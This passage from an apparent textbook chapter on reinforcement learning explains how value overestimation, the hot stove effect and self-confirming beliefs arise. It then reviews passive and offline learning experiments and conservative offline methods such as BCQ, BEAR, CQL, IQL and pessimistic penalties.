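An agent that learns by acting tends to try the actions it overrates, which tests its estimates of them. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that extrapolation error may even be useful in that case, because it works like optimism in the face of uncertainty, a family of exploration methods that deliberately raise the estimates of little-known actions. Van Hasselt and colleagues warn against confusing maximisation bias with such methods. The methods give a bonus to actions the agent is uncertain about, whereas maximisation bias arises only after updating, when the estimates already look settled.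 The bias can also lead the agent to places where it has nothing to learn.

Their own experiments support the warning. They studied DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a deep neural network, on Atari 2600 video games. DQN learns by playing, yet its estimates ended up consistently higher, and sometimes vastly higher, than the returns its policy actually earned. The games are deterministic, so random outcomes could not have caused these errors. In two games with extreme overestimation, scores fell when the overestimation began. Separating the choice of an action from its evaluation made the estimates much more accurate and raised scores in several games. An agent can correct its estimate of an overrated action by trying it, but each update also introduces new bias, and in a large network the corrections do not always offset it.

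### How a greedy learner gives up the better action

Underestimates, unlike overestimates, can persist because the agent avoids the actions it underestimates and so gets no evidence to correct them. Suppose an agent can choose between a known action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and an unknown one that gives 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The unknown action is better, with an expected reward of 0.6. The agent tries it once and keeps choosing it as long as its average reward so far is at least 0.5. If that average drops below 0.5, the agent returns to the known action and never switches back, because it gets no further evidence about the other one.

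The average is at least 0.5 as long as successes are at least as numerous as failures, so the agent gives up the first time that failures are one ahead. Let x be the probability that this ever happens. With probability 0.4 the first trial fails, and it happens immediately. With probability 0.6 the first trial succeeds, and failures then have to gain one on successes twice over, which has probability x². So

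x = 0.4 + 0.6x².

The solutions are 2/3 and 1. The smaller one applies because successes are more likely than failures, so their lead tends to grow. The agent has a two-thirds probability of permanently abandoning the better action, including a 40% probability of doing so after a single trial. Averaged over many such agents, the final estimate of the action's value is about 0.31, roughly half the true value.

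Now suppose that the unknown action gives a reward with probability 0.4, which makes it worse than the known one. An agent following the same rule is certain to give it up eventually, after five trials on average. The agent therefore always recognizes a worse action, but it misses a better one two times out of three.

A greedy agent ignores the information a trial provides for later choices. Taking this information into account helps but does not guarantee that the agent learns the truth. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who does not know how demand depends on price and chooses among a finite set of prices. The seller plans optimally, discounting future profits and valuing what each price reveals, but may still never learn the true demand. After a run of bad luck with one price, the expected benefit of testing it further can be smaller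 than the expected loss of profit. An optimal seller then stops testing that price, so the mistaken belief about it remains.

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), Denrell and March called the general pattern the hot stove effect. (Mark Twain wrote of a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoids cold ones too.) Learners that repeat what has worked become biased against actions that seem worse at first than they are. This particularly affects risky actions, because their variable results produce more bad first impressions. It also affects new actions. An observer could easily mistake the bias for a dislike of risk or change. Trust between people may work similarly, since people usually find out whether a stranger deserved their trust only if they gave it.

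Denrell and March also found that slower or less precise learning weakens the effect but makes agents stay longer with poor actions. In the example above, if the agent gives up only when failures outnumber successes by three, the probability that it abandons the better action falls from 67% to 30%. But when the unknown action is the worse one, the agent takes 15 trials on average to drop it, instead of five.

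### Trying an action less often

An agent that uses epsilon-greedy exploration keeps taking actions with low estimates, but less often. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that this is enough to bias the average of the payoffs it observes. In his example, payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A learner observes two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The expected average of all the payoffs a learner observes is −0.14, and 59% of learners end up with a negative average.

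The bias arises because the learner samples an action less after bad early payoffs, so those payoffs keep more weight in its average. For example, if an action's true mean payoff is 0 and the first two payoffs average +1, ten more payoffs bring the expected overall average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1 and the learner samples only once more, the expected overall average is −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, so the learner underestimates the action on average. The bias grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the payoffs, but regular exploration eventually corrects it.

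The direction of the error depends on the sampling rule. Denrell shows that a learner who samples more after a bad start than after a good one ends up with averages that are too high. For example, a safety inspector who returns often to sites that failed their first inspection and rarely to sites that passed would tend to overrate the sites as a whole.

A Bayesian learner avoids part of the problem by starting from a prior probability distribution and weighing evidence by sample size. The final estimates of many such learners average to the prior mean if their true values follow the prior. Most learners still end up below that mean when payoffs and prior are both normal and higher first estimates lead to larger samples. Learners with high first estimates collect more data, so their estimates move further, and more estimates fall from above the prior mean to below it than move the other way.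 The remaining high estimates are far enough above the mean to balance the average.

### Beliefs that no observation contradicts

In economics, a self-confirming equilibrium is a situation in a game with several players where each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about the others (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*). The beliefs must be correct about everything that happens in the course of play. They can still be wrong about what would happen if somebody acted differently, because nobody ever observes anything that contradicts them.

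*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) applies a similar idea to a single agent's beliefs about cause and effect. In a steady state, the agent's action is optimal given its beliefs, including the value of what it might learn, and the results of that action leave the beliefs unchanged. In one example, an imaginary tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day, convinced that the sun would not rise without it. The sun rises each time, as the belief predicts. The tribe values performing the ritual at 9 a day and skipping it at 0. Skipping it once would refute the belief, but because the tribe gives the belief a probability of one, it sees nothing to learn from skipping, however much it cares about the future. Proofs about ideal reasoners with similarly dogmatic priors raise the same difficulty.

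They contrast the ritual with a story from colonial India. A governor offers a bounty for dead cobras, expecting fewer snakes. People start to breed cobras for the money, some escape, and the number of snakes rises. In the model, the governor expects a payoff of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but gets −5, so he revises his beliefs and withdraws the bounty. His belief was as wrong as the tribe's, but it led him to try the action he was wrong about, while the tribe's belief keeps the tribe from trying the action it is wrong about. Fudenberg and Levine (2008) draw the same contrast for economic policy. A mistaken belief that leads to a new policy produces evidence against itself, but a self-confirming mistake is corrected only with enough experimentation with other actions.

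Patient learners do experiment, and this removes some false beliefs more easily than others. In *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2006), Fudenberg and Levine discuss a rule in the Babylonian Code of Hammurabi that judged an accusation by whether the accused survived in a river. They argue that a superstition is more likely to last if it concerns events two or more steps away from normal behaviour. One unusual act can expose a false belief about its immediate result, but a false belief about the river is exposed only if later events also lead to the ordeal.

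False beliefs can keep changing indefinitely. In another example from Halpern and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses left or right. She is sure that one pays 75% of the time and the other 50%, but does not know which. In fact, both pay 50% of the time. While she chooses right, she learns that it pays half the time, wrongly concludes that left pays more, and switches. The same then happens with left, so she switches back and forth forever, each time coming to overrate the action she is not taking.

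An agent might instead suspect that its beliefs are incomplete. Halpern and colleagues model this by giving each action a probability of surprise and assigning a value to surprises in general. A poorly rated action with a high chance of surprise then becomes attractive, but only when no available action has a good known payoff. The tribe sees the sun rise every morning, so it would have little reason to skip the ritual.

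## Controlled experiments on agents that learn without acting

An agent that acts collects different data from one that does not, so comparing the two usually mixes the effect of acting with the effect of the data. To separate these effects, researchers train two agents with the same algorithm on the same data and let only one choose what to do. The agent that only learns usually ends up much worse at the task.

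### Three experiments with a hopping robot

Fujimoto and colleagues ran the founding experiments in Hopper, a simulation in which a one-legged robot learns to hop forward by turning its joints. They used DDPG, a method that extends Q-learning to actions on a continuous scale. One neural network estimates Q-values, and another learns to output the action with the highest estimate. In each experiment, one DDPG agent produced the data and another learned from them. The learner acted only in test runs, which did not affect its training.

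In the final-buffer experiment, the first agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise added to its actions, to make the data as varied as possible. The learner then trained on everything that agent had experienced. In the concurrent experiment, both agents trained side by side for a million steps on the same growing store of data, with less noise added to the first agent's actions. In the imitation experiment, the data came from a million steps of expert behaviour by a fully trained agent.

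In all three experiments, the learner did significantly worse than the agent that generated the data. The concurrent result is the most surprising, because the gap was large in every trial even though the two agents shared an algorithm and a dataset and differed mainly in their random starting weights. The learner's value estimates diverged, while the acting agent's stayed stable. In the final-buffer experiment, the learner's estimates were highly unstable despite the varied data.

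The expert data contained few examples of actions worse than the expert's. The learner trained on it soon began to choose actions the expert would not have taken. Its estimates rapidly diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

Fujimoto and colleagues also tried two much simpler tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching for a target with a two-jointed arm. DDPG learned these tasks from only 5,000 steps of random actions. Random actions cover most of what can happen in such small problems, but not in hopping, because a robot that moves at random soon falls over.

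### An active and a passive learner

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed the concurrent experiment into a general method. They modelled it on a 1963 psychology experiment by Held and Hein, who gave two young animals the same visual input but let only one of them control the movement. Only the animal that controlled the movement developed adequate vision.

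The basic test pairs an active agent with a passive one. Both use Double DQN, the version of DQN that separates choosing an action from evaluating it. The active agent plays the game with epsilon-greedy exploration and trains on batches drawn from its most recent million steps. The passive agent trains on the same batches in the same order, but its network starts from different random weights. Training lasts 200 rounds of a million steps each, and both agents play the game as a test after each round.

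Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn well from data that were sufficient for the active one. Ostrovski and colleagues call this the tandem effect, and they also found it with other algorithms and in simpler control tasks. The two networks gave similar values to the actions the active agent usually took, but their values for other actions differed more. After 100 million steps, their highest-rated actions differed, on average, in more than 75% of the recorded states.

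Such differences don't always matter. Pong, for example, has only three actions, and in many states none of them has irreversible consequences, so a policy can play well even if its value estimates are somewhat wrong.

In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew during training. The passive agent struggled in many more games, so strong overestimation cannot fully explain its difficulties.

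### Swapping the targets

Bootstrapping is an obvious possible cause, because it lets a wrong estimate for an untried action enter the targets for recorded ones. A Double DQN target uses one network to choose the next action and a delayed copy of that network to estimate that action's value. To test the role of bootstrapping, Ostrovski and colleagues changed the passive agent's targets by replacing its choice of next action, its estimate of that action's value, or both, with those of the active agent.

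Using the active agent's valuations removed almost all of the passive network's overestimation, while using only the active agent's choices made the network underestimate instead. When the researchers replaced both, the two networks trained on the same sequence of targets, which was good enough for the active agent to learn to play well. But the performance gap narrowed only a little, and the passive agent still learned effectively only in the easiest games.

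Suppose that action A is worth 10, action B is worth 8, and the data contain only A. Both networks learn the correct value for A because they receive the same targets for it. If the passive network's estimate for B is 10.5, the passive agent will choose B every time. An active agent with the same wrong estimate would try B and correct the estimate. The passive agent will keep making the wrong choice even if its error never grows beyond 2.5 points.

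Ostrovski and colleagues also trained the passive network to match the active network's values for every action in each recorded state, including actions the active agent did not take there. This greatly reduced the gap and closed it in some games. The passive network could therefore represent a good policy, and much of what it had lacked was information about the actions not taken. The gap that remained in other games may come from states the active agent rarely visited.

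### A good agent that gets worse on its own data

The forked runs rule out the possibility that the passive agent in the tandem runs fails to catch up because it starts with a different network. Ostrovski and colleagues trained an agent partway, made an exact copy of it, and stopped the original from learning. The original kept playing, and the copy trained on the resulting data. The copy therefore started out playing as well as the original, and the data came from the same policy the copy had at the fork.

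The copy's performance still decayed rapidly in all but the easiest games. In another variant of the experiment, the copy trained only on the original agent's last million steps before the fork, and its performance declined more slowly but otherwise similarly. Those steps came from many successive versions of the agent, so they probably included more alternatives than an endless stream of data from a single version.

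The researchers then removed the maximum from the targets by training the copy with SARSA. Finally, they removed bootstrapping by training the network to predict the returns that had followed each recorded action, so its targets contained no estimates. In these last runs, its predictions for the recorded data became accurate, but its play collapsed as badly as before. Networks that started from random weights also learned to predict the recorded returns, yet never played better than chance.

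Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but does not cause it. They attribute the failure mainly to a flexible network extrapolating from data that contain too few alternative actions. Later accounts, such as *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still describe bootstrapping as a major way overestimation spreads.

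These accounts are compatible if they are meant to explain different failures. A network that predicts actual returns has fixed targets, so its errors can't feed back into them. Without some such feedback, estimates can't grow without limit as they did in Hopper, but a network can still rank actions wrongly if it generalizes badly to actions missing from the data. The evidence against bootstrapping as the root cause is strong for the games tested, but most of the detailed experiments used only four Atari games. Bootstrapping may matter more with continuous actions, where training pushes a policy network toward any action that the value network overrates.

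### What helped the passive agent

If the passive agent does poorly because its data contains too few alternative actions, more random behaviour by the active agent should help, and it did. With a higher ε, the passive agent's score was a substantially larger fraction of the active agent's. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit, because random actions also lower the active agent's own score in games that require precision. The forked runs avoid this problem because the copy starts equally good at every ε, and more random data also helped the copy keep its skill.

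By contrast, the gap hardly changed in a test where the game sometimes ignored the chosen action and repeated the previous one. This randomness made outcomes less predictable but gave the passive agent little new information about actions the active agent avoided.

Training the passive agent on a small amount of its own experience was much more effective. The gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20% of its training data came from its own play, and disappeared when half did. An agent's own play is especially informative because it contains the actions that the agent currently overrates.

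More training on the same data made the passive agent worse, so it was not simply learning too slowly. The design of the network also mattered. In small control tasks, the gap was smaller for wider networks, which have more units in each layer, and larger for deeper ones, which have more layers. Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that wide networks have less need to generalise to rare actions, while deep networks tend towards overly simple solutions. (One sentence in their appendix gives the opposite relationship for both while claiming to confirm the main result, so it is probably a slip.)

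They also let the passive agent use some of the active agent's network layers and train only the rest. The more layers the agents shared, the better the passive agent played. When it trained only the final layer, it matched the active agent. This suggests that much of the passive agent's worse performance comes from learning to represent states using data it did not collect.

### Why offline learning succeeded with fifty million records

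Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, got a much more encouraging result on the same type of game. They trained DQN agents online on 60 Atari games and stored everything the agents experienced, about 50 million records per agent and game. They then trained new agents on these records alone, with no method for keeping them close to the recorded behaviour.

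The original DQN algorithm reached a median score of 83.4% offline, on a scale where random play scores 0% and the fully trained online DQN agent scores 100%. Replacing only its rule for adjusting weights with Adam, a common method, raised the median to 111.9%. The best algorithm, which trains on random mixtures of many value estimates, reached 123.8% and beat the online agent in 49 of the 60 games.

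The size and variety of the data explain part of the contrast with the tandem experiments. The records cover all of an agent's training, from clumsy early play to skilled later play, so they include many actions that the agent later abandoned. A passive agent in the tandem experiments sees similar data over time, but only the latest million steps at any moment. Once the active agent settles on a way of playing, examples of other actions drop out of the stored data while training continues.

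Agarwal and colleagues tested how much dataset size matters by randomly removing whole episodes from the data for five games. With 10% of the data, or about five million records, their better algorithms still roughly matched online DQN in most games. With 1%, or about 500,000 records, performance fell drastically. They also cite an earlier Atari study in which standard algorithms failed on data from a single, partly trained agent, which suggests that the variety of the data matters as well as its size.

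But the size of the data store is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Ostrovski and colleagues gave their passive agent a larger store of past data, it did somewhat better, but the change mainly delayed its decline. They also tried the Adam optimizer, which improved both agents without changing the gap between them.

Another part of the explanation is how the two studies measured success. Agarwal and colleagues tested their agents in the game throughout training and reported the best performance. They note that scores began to fall after a certain amount of training, and that they used the tests to decide when to stop. An agent with no access to the game would need another way to decide. The success of Agarwal and colleagues is therefore compatible with Ostrovski and colleagues' conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed data if training goes on indefinitely.

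Agarwal and colleagues also challenged the final-buffer result. They collected similar data with a DDPG agent on three simulated robot tasks and trained several algorithms on that data. DDPG did poorly offline, but TD3, a newer algorithm designed to reduce overestimation, did significantly better than the agent that had collected the data. TD3 also roughly matched BCQ, which Fujimoto and colleagues had designed for fixed data. The final-buffer failure was therefore partly a weakness of DDPG. This test did not repeat the concurrent or imitation experiments, which used less varied data.

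### Where the estimates go wrong

More recent work has measured the errors themselves. In *For SALE*, Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023) enlarged the part of a value network's input that depends on the action, and found that the errors also occur in agents that act. In a simulated four-legged robot, sudden jumps in the estimated value coincided with large dips in reward. The agent recovered because it kept acting and collecting new data.

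In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) used a simulator to check value estimates for actions missing from the data. They trained an agent to make a simulated dog walk and held out 5% of its steps. They later reset the simulator to the held-out states, let the agent's current policy choose an action, and observed the result. The value network's error was larger on the held-out steps than on the training data, and larger still on the actions the current policy chose. Ordinary overfitting can explain the first increase, because the held-out steps came from the same behaviour as the training data, but the further increase comes from the change in actions.

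This agent already had the most common safeguards against overestimation and was still collecting data. Its overestimation grew when Voelcker and colleagues made 8 or 16 training updates per new step instead of one, which fits the finding that extra training harms a passive agent. Its estimates did not diverge completely, but severe early overestimation faded slowly. The researchers then replaced 5% of the training data with a learned model's predictions of the outcomes of the current policy's actions, which was enough to stabilise training.

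*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) measures how extreme the highest-rated actions are. The researchers trained value networks on four standard datasets using SARSA, so that no maximum entered the targets, and then looked for the action with the highest estimate in each state. The table shows the average size of the actions as a fraction of the largest size possible:

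| Task | Recorded actions | Highest-rated actions |
|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Small maze | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Very large maze | 0.81 | 0.98 |

The highest-rated actions are nearly always at the edge of what the robot can do. The paper attributes this to the way common neural networks extrapolate. Beyond the data, their output tends to continue in a straight line, like the line through the sepsis survival rates earlier. If the estimated value is rising where the data end, it keeps rising until the action reaches its physical limit. Layer normalisation, a standard technique that limits how large the estimates can become, hardly changed these figures. The figures do not measure how much reward the extreme actions would earn, and in some tasks an extreme action may be the best one.

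Untried actions that resemble recorded ones carry less risk. Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood*, treat each state and action together as a point, x. The convex hull of the data contains all the recorded points and every weighted average of them. If x₀ is the recorded point closest to x, and d is the distance between them, they show for an idealised, very wide network that

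|Q(x) − Q(x₀)| ≤ C (√m √d + 2d),

where C is a constant and m is the smaller of the two points' distances from the origin. Within the hull and a limited band around it, d cannot exceed a fixed value, so the estimates can't run away. Further out, the bound grows with d and eventually rules out very little.

The bound limits how much estimates can differ from each other, but they are accurate only if the true values also vary smoothly. Suppose the records show drivers steering left or right around a tree, always safely. Driving straight into the tree is an average of those actions, so it lies inside the hull, and a smooth network would probably give it a high value too.

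### Agents that learn a model of the world

The original experiments used agents that learn values directly from data. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, repeated them with DreamerV3, which first learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. It then trains its policy on experience generated by that model. An environment's rules don't depend on who is acting, so a world model might seem easier to learn from another agent's data than values are.

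Chen and colleagues ran about 2,000 experiments on 31 tasks. They compared an active agent with a tandem agent, which received the same data in the same order, and a passive agent, which could use all of the active agent's data from the start. The tandem and passive agents often did worse than the active agent, though the passive agent sometimes learned faster at first and needed no help in a few tasks. In a maze task that only the active agent solved, the states along its route typically appeared 650 times in the data, compared with 54.5 times for states along the passive agent's route and 37 for the tandem agent's. When the passive and tandem agents reached unfamiliar places, their world models predicted badly and their policies made further mistakes.

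Chen and colleagues gave some tandem agents an exact copy of the active agent's world model at every step of training. This nearly closed the gap between the tandem and active agents in one hopping task, but left a large gap in a task with a four-legged robot. Differences in the policy alone can therefore lead an agent away from familiar states.

As in Hopper, passive agents learned poorly from expert data. Those trained only on the second half of the active agent's data, when it was already skilled, did worse than those that also trained on its early attempts. Data from an agent that deliberately sought out situations its model could not yet predict were more helpful, and passive agents trained on them generally did better than the agent that collected them. In difficult tasks, however, pure exploration produced a lot of irrelevant data, and combining exploration with pursuing the task's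 reward could work better.

Chen and colleagues also confirmed that a little self-generated data, generally 10% of the training data, was enough for the passive agent to perform as well as the active agent. They reduced this to an average of 5.67% by collecting new data only when the world model's error in test runs was more than 1.35 times its error on the stored data. To make that comparison, the agent had to play four test episodes after every 5,000 steps of training, so the method still requires regular access to the environment.

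## Training methods that distrust untried actions

An offline agent cannot correct its overestimates by acting, so designers of offline methods try to keep overrated actions from influencing what the agent learns and does. Some methods restrict the agent to actions like those in the records, some lower its estimates for actions unlike them, and some train the agent without using its estimates for those unfamiliar actions.

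### Restricting the choice of actions

After their experiments with the hopping robot, Fujimoto and colleagues changed the Q-learning target so that its maximum covers only actions that the records contain in the next state:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with a′ among the actions recorded in s′.

When an agent stores its values in a table and considers only recorded actions, its training targets never use the starting value of an untried action. In the earlier sepsis example, such an agent ignores the starting value of 0 for no treatment and compares only the recorded treatments.

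This method provably finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions, provided that each action always has the same result and that the records continue from every state they reach. From any recorded state, that policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy. It can do better by joining the good part of one record to the good part of another. But if results vary, a single record can mislead. If only one patient received a treatment, and that patient survived, the treatment would appear to guarantee survival, and the restriction would allow it because it was recorded.

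A robot is almost never in exactly the same state twice, so the practical version, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), looks for actions that resemble recorded ones. A generative model, a network trained to imitate the recorded actions, generates several candidate actions for the current state. Another network adjusts each candidate within a fixed limit to raise its estimated value, and the agent takes the candidate with the highest estimate. BCQ only imitates the records if it uses one candidate and no adjustment, and it becomes ordinary Q-learning if the candidates and adjustments are unlimited.

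BCQ also trains two value networks and gives the lower of their estimates more weight in the target. With a weight of 0.75 on the lower estimate, estimates of 4 and 10 combine to 5.5, compared with a plain average of 7. The networks tend to disagree most where data are scarce, so the extra weight steers the agent away from actions that lead to unfamiliar states.

A method that keeps the new policy's probabilities close to the behaviour policy's can be too strict. Suppose doctors gave treatment A to 90% of similar patients and treatment B to 10%, and B works better. A policy that has to stay near those proportions cannot give B to most patients, even though the records contain plenty of evidence about it. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) introduced BEAR, which would allow a policy that always chooses B. BEAR only requires the policy to stay within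 the support of the behaviour policy, meaning the set of actions that the behaviour policy sometimes takes.

BEAR enforces the condition by comparing a small sample of the new policy's actions with a small sample of recorded ones. With such small samples, its measure of the difference, maximum mean discrepancy, depends little on how often each action occurs. The constraint on support is therefore only approximate.

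Restricting the policy does not remove the errors in the value network. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) trained BEAR on expert data from the hopping robot. The highest estimate among several random actions exceeded the estimates for recorded actions, the gap grew during training, and the policy eventually deteriorated.

### Conservative Q-learning

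Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method that Kumar and colleagues propose instead, changes the estimates themselves. It adds a penalty to the usual squared error, so that training minimises the average over the records of

α [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − mean of Q(s, a) over recorded actions ] + ½ ( target − Q(s, a) )².

The last term is the ordinary Q-learning error. The logarithm of the sum over all actions in the state acts as a soft maximum, always a little above the highest estimate. Minimising it lowers the estimates of whichever actions look best, while subtracting the mean over recorded actions raises the estimates of those actions. α sets the strength of the penalty relative to the error term.

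Suppose a state has three actions with estimates of 2, 1 and 5, and the records contain only the first two, equally often. The soft maximum is 5.07 and the recorded mean is 1.5, so the penalty is 3.57α. Its slope for each estimate is the action's softmax weight, exp Q divided by the sum of all three exponentials, minus the action's share of the records. With α at 1, a gradient step of size 1 on the penalty alone gives:

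| Action | Estimate | Softmax weight | Share of records | Slope | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | 2.45 |
| Second | 1 | 0.02 | 0.50 | −0.48 | 1.48 |
| Third | 5 | 0.94 | 0 | +0.94 | 4.06 |

The step cuts the third action's lead over the first from 3 to about 1.6. The squared error then pulls the first two estimates back towards their targets. The third action has no records and therefore no target, so its estimate keeps falling. If the other two stay near 2 and 1, the third soon drops below them. The downward push on the third estimate never reaches zero, but it weakens as the action's softmax weight shrinks, and at an estimate of −5 it is about 1,400 times weaker than at 5.

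### What the lower bound covers

Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL gives a cautious estimate of a policy's value. Their analysis starts with a table and a general distribution μ of actions to penalise. Let b be an action's share of the records in some state, and T its target. The part of the objective that involves this action's estimate Q is

α ( μ − b ) Q + ½ b ( Q − T )².

Setting the derivative to zero gives the update

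Q = T − α ( μ / b − 1 ).

CQL therefore lowers an action's estimate below the target if μ favours the action more than the records do, and raises it if μ favours the action less. Suppose μ is the new policy π, which picks one action 80% of the time and another 20%, while the records contain each half of the time. The update lowers the first estimate by 0.6α and raises the second by 0.6α. On average over the policy's own choices, the estimate falls by 0.8 × 0.6α − 0.2 × 0.6α = 0.36α. In general this average reduction is α times

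D = Σ ( π − b )² / b,

which is never negative and is zero only if the new policy copies the behaviour policy.

The main theorem is that, with high probability, the policy's estimated value in every recorded state is no higher than its true value. This requires μ to equal π and α to be large enough to outweigh the sampling error, which shrinks as records accumulate. The bound applies to the average over the policy's actions, so the estimate for a single action can still be too high. A simpler version of CQL leaves out the term that raises the estimates for recorded actions. Each action's estimate is then a lower bound if α is large enough, but the estimates are lower than necessary.

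The paper's theorems cover actions that are rare in the records but not those that are missing. The theorem for single estimates requires the penalised actions to lie within the support of the recorded ones, and its derivation assumes, for simplicity, that every action occurs at least once in every recorded state. Both versions of the update divide by b, so they are undefined for a missing action. For such an action the squared error disappears, and the remaining term, αμQ, has no minimum. Training therefore keeps lowering the estimate until training stops or the estimate reaches a limit set by the programmer.

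In a table, the estimate for an absent action still eventually falls below all the others. Kumar and colleagues also show that CQL in effect maximises the return predicted from the records minus a penalty proportional to D. D is infinite if the policy gives any probability to an absent action, so CQL in a table ends up forbidding such actions, much as the restricted maximum does. In a neural network, where recorded and absent actions share weights, how far the estimate for an absent action falls depends on the architecture, the strength of the penalty and the length of training. The paper extends the lower bound to linear models and an idealised type of network, but leaves deep networks in general to future work.

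Its support for deep networks is therefore experimental. The table shows how far the estimated value of the learned policy was above or below the return the policy actually earned in the hopping task. The data came from a partly trained policy, from a mixture of policies, or from partly trained and expert policies together:

| Data | CQL | CQL without the raising term | BEAR | Lowest of 20 networks |
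|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained | −7 | −157 | +4 | +885,000 |
| Mixture | −11 | −23 | +1,399 | +2,470 |
| Partly trained and expert | −43 | −151 | +66 | +24,050 |

Only the two versions of CQL produced estimates below the true return, and including the term that raises the estimated values of recorded actions brought those estimates much closer to it. Taking the lowest of 20 networks' estimates, a common safeguard, did not prevent enormous overestimates. These results are averages over many states, so they don't show whether the estimates for individual actions were accurate.

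### Implicit Q-learning

CQL has to query the estimates for untried actions in order to push them down. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) avoids such queries during training. Its method, implicit Q-learning (IQL), learns a separate value V(s) for each state using only the actions recorded there, and builds the targets for Q from V:

target = r + γ V(s′).

If V(s) were the plain average over recorded actions, the agent would only learn how well the behaviour policy does. IQL instead fits V with an expectile loss, which weights errors differently depending on their direction. With u = Q(s, a) − V(s), the loss is

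τ u² if u is positive, and (1 − τ) u² if u is negative.

When τ is above 0.5, an action that is better than V counts for more than one that is worse, so V moves up towards the best recorded actions. The three actions in the earlier example have estimates of 2, 1 and 5. The third never enters the calculation. For the other two, the loss is smallest when τ(2 − V) = (1 − τ)(V − 1), which gives V = 1 + τ. V is 1.5 at a τ of 0.5, 1.7 at 0.7 and 1.99 at 0.99. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes τ as controlling the degree of optimism within the data.

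IQL then trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each one by exp(β(Q − V)). *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) describes β as moving the learned policy between the behaviour policy and the greedy one. In the example, a β of 0 splits the probability evenly between the two recorded actions, a β of 1 gives the better action 73%, and a β of 3 gives it 95%.

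Unlike a true maximum, an expectile depends on how often each action occurs. If two actions are worth 1 and 2, and the better one makes up only 1% of the records, a τ of 0.7 gives V = 1.02, so the better action barely affects V. Raising τ to 0.99 increases V to 1.5 but also gives more weight to estimates that are too high by chance. IQL limits this problem by fitting Q and V separately. Q averages over the possible results of an action, so a lucky result doesn't by itself make the action look good.

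Keeping untried actions out of training stops errors in their Q-values from spreading but does not correct those errors. The Q network may still give the third action a value of 5. If a programmer later replaced the imitation policy with one that picks the action with the highest Q-value, the agent would again choose the overrated action.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Restricting an agent to recorded actions does not help it judge actions with very few records. Suppose one action has a true mean reward of 0.5 and 100 records, while ten others each have a true mean of 0 and one record. Rewards have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten single rewards averages 1.54, as in the earlier calculation of maximisation bias, and an agent that picks the action with the highest average recorded reward chooses one of those ten about 97% of the time.

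*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) analyses a general remedy, subtracting from each estimate a penalty that reflects its uncertainty. If the penalty is 3 divided by the square root of the number of records, it is 0.3 for the well-recorded action and 3 for the others. The well-recorded action then scores about 0.2 and the best of the others about −1.46, and the agent makes the wrong choice less than 1% of the time.

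For a sequence of decisions, their algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates the target for every state and action, subtracts Γ, cuts the result to the range of possible returns and picks the highest. The penalty has to be large enough that, with high probability, no estimated target is off by more than Γ. If this holds, the learned policy's shortfall compared with the best policy is at most

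2 × the expected sum of Γ along the path of the best policy.

For a single decision, the proof takes three steps. The chosen action's true value is at least its penalised estimate. That estimate is at least as high as the best action's penalised estimate, because the agent picks the action with the highest one. The best action's penalised estimate is at most 2Γ below its true value, since the original estimate can be too low by up to Γ and the agent then subtracts another Γ. The chosen action is therefore at most 2Γ worse than the best one, which is 0.6 in the example, however many poorly recorded alternatives there are.

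The guarantee is strong only if the records cover the best policy. If that policy depends on an action missing from the records, Γ has to span nearly the whole range of possible returns, and the bound is almost uninformative. But the same argument applies to any other policy, so the agent will do nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover thoroughly. In the linear setting that Jin and colleagues study, good coverage of the best policy alone is enough for the bound on the shortfall to shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records, so four times as many records halve it.

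These methods also assume that, for a given state and action, rewards and next states follow the same probabilities in the records as they would for the new agent. Hidden confounding violates this assumption. In the earlier example of frail and robust patients, if there were thousands of records for both options, a penalty based on the number of records would be tiny, and the agent would withhold a useful drug.

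### When optimism does as well

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, asked whether theory really favours pessimism. They studied a single choice among k actions, where each action has at least one record, and compared rules that pick the action with the highest value of

average recorded reward + c / √(number of records).

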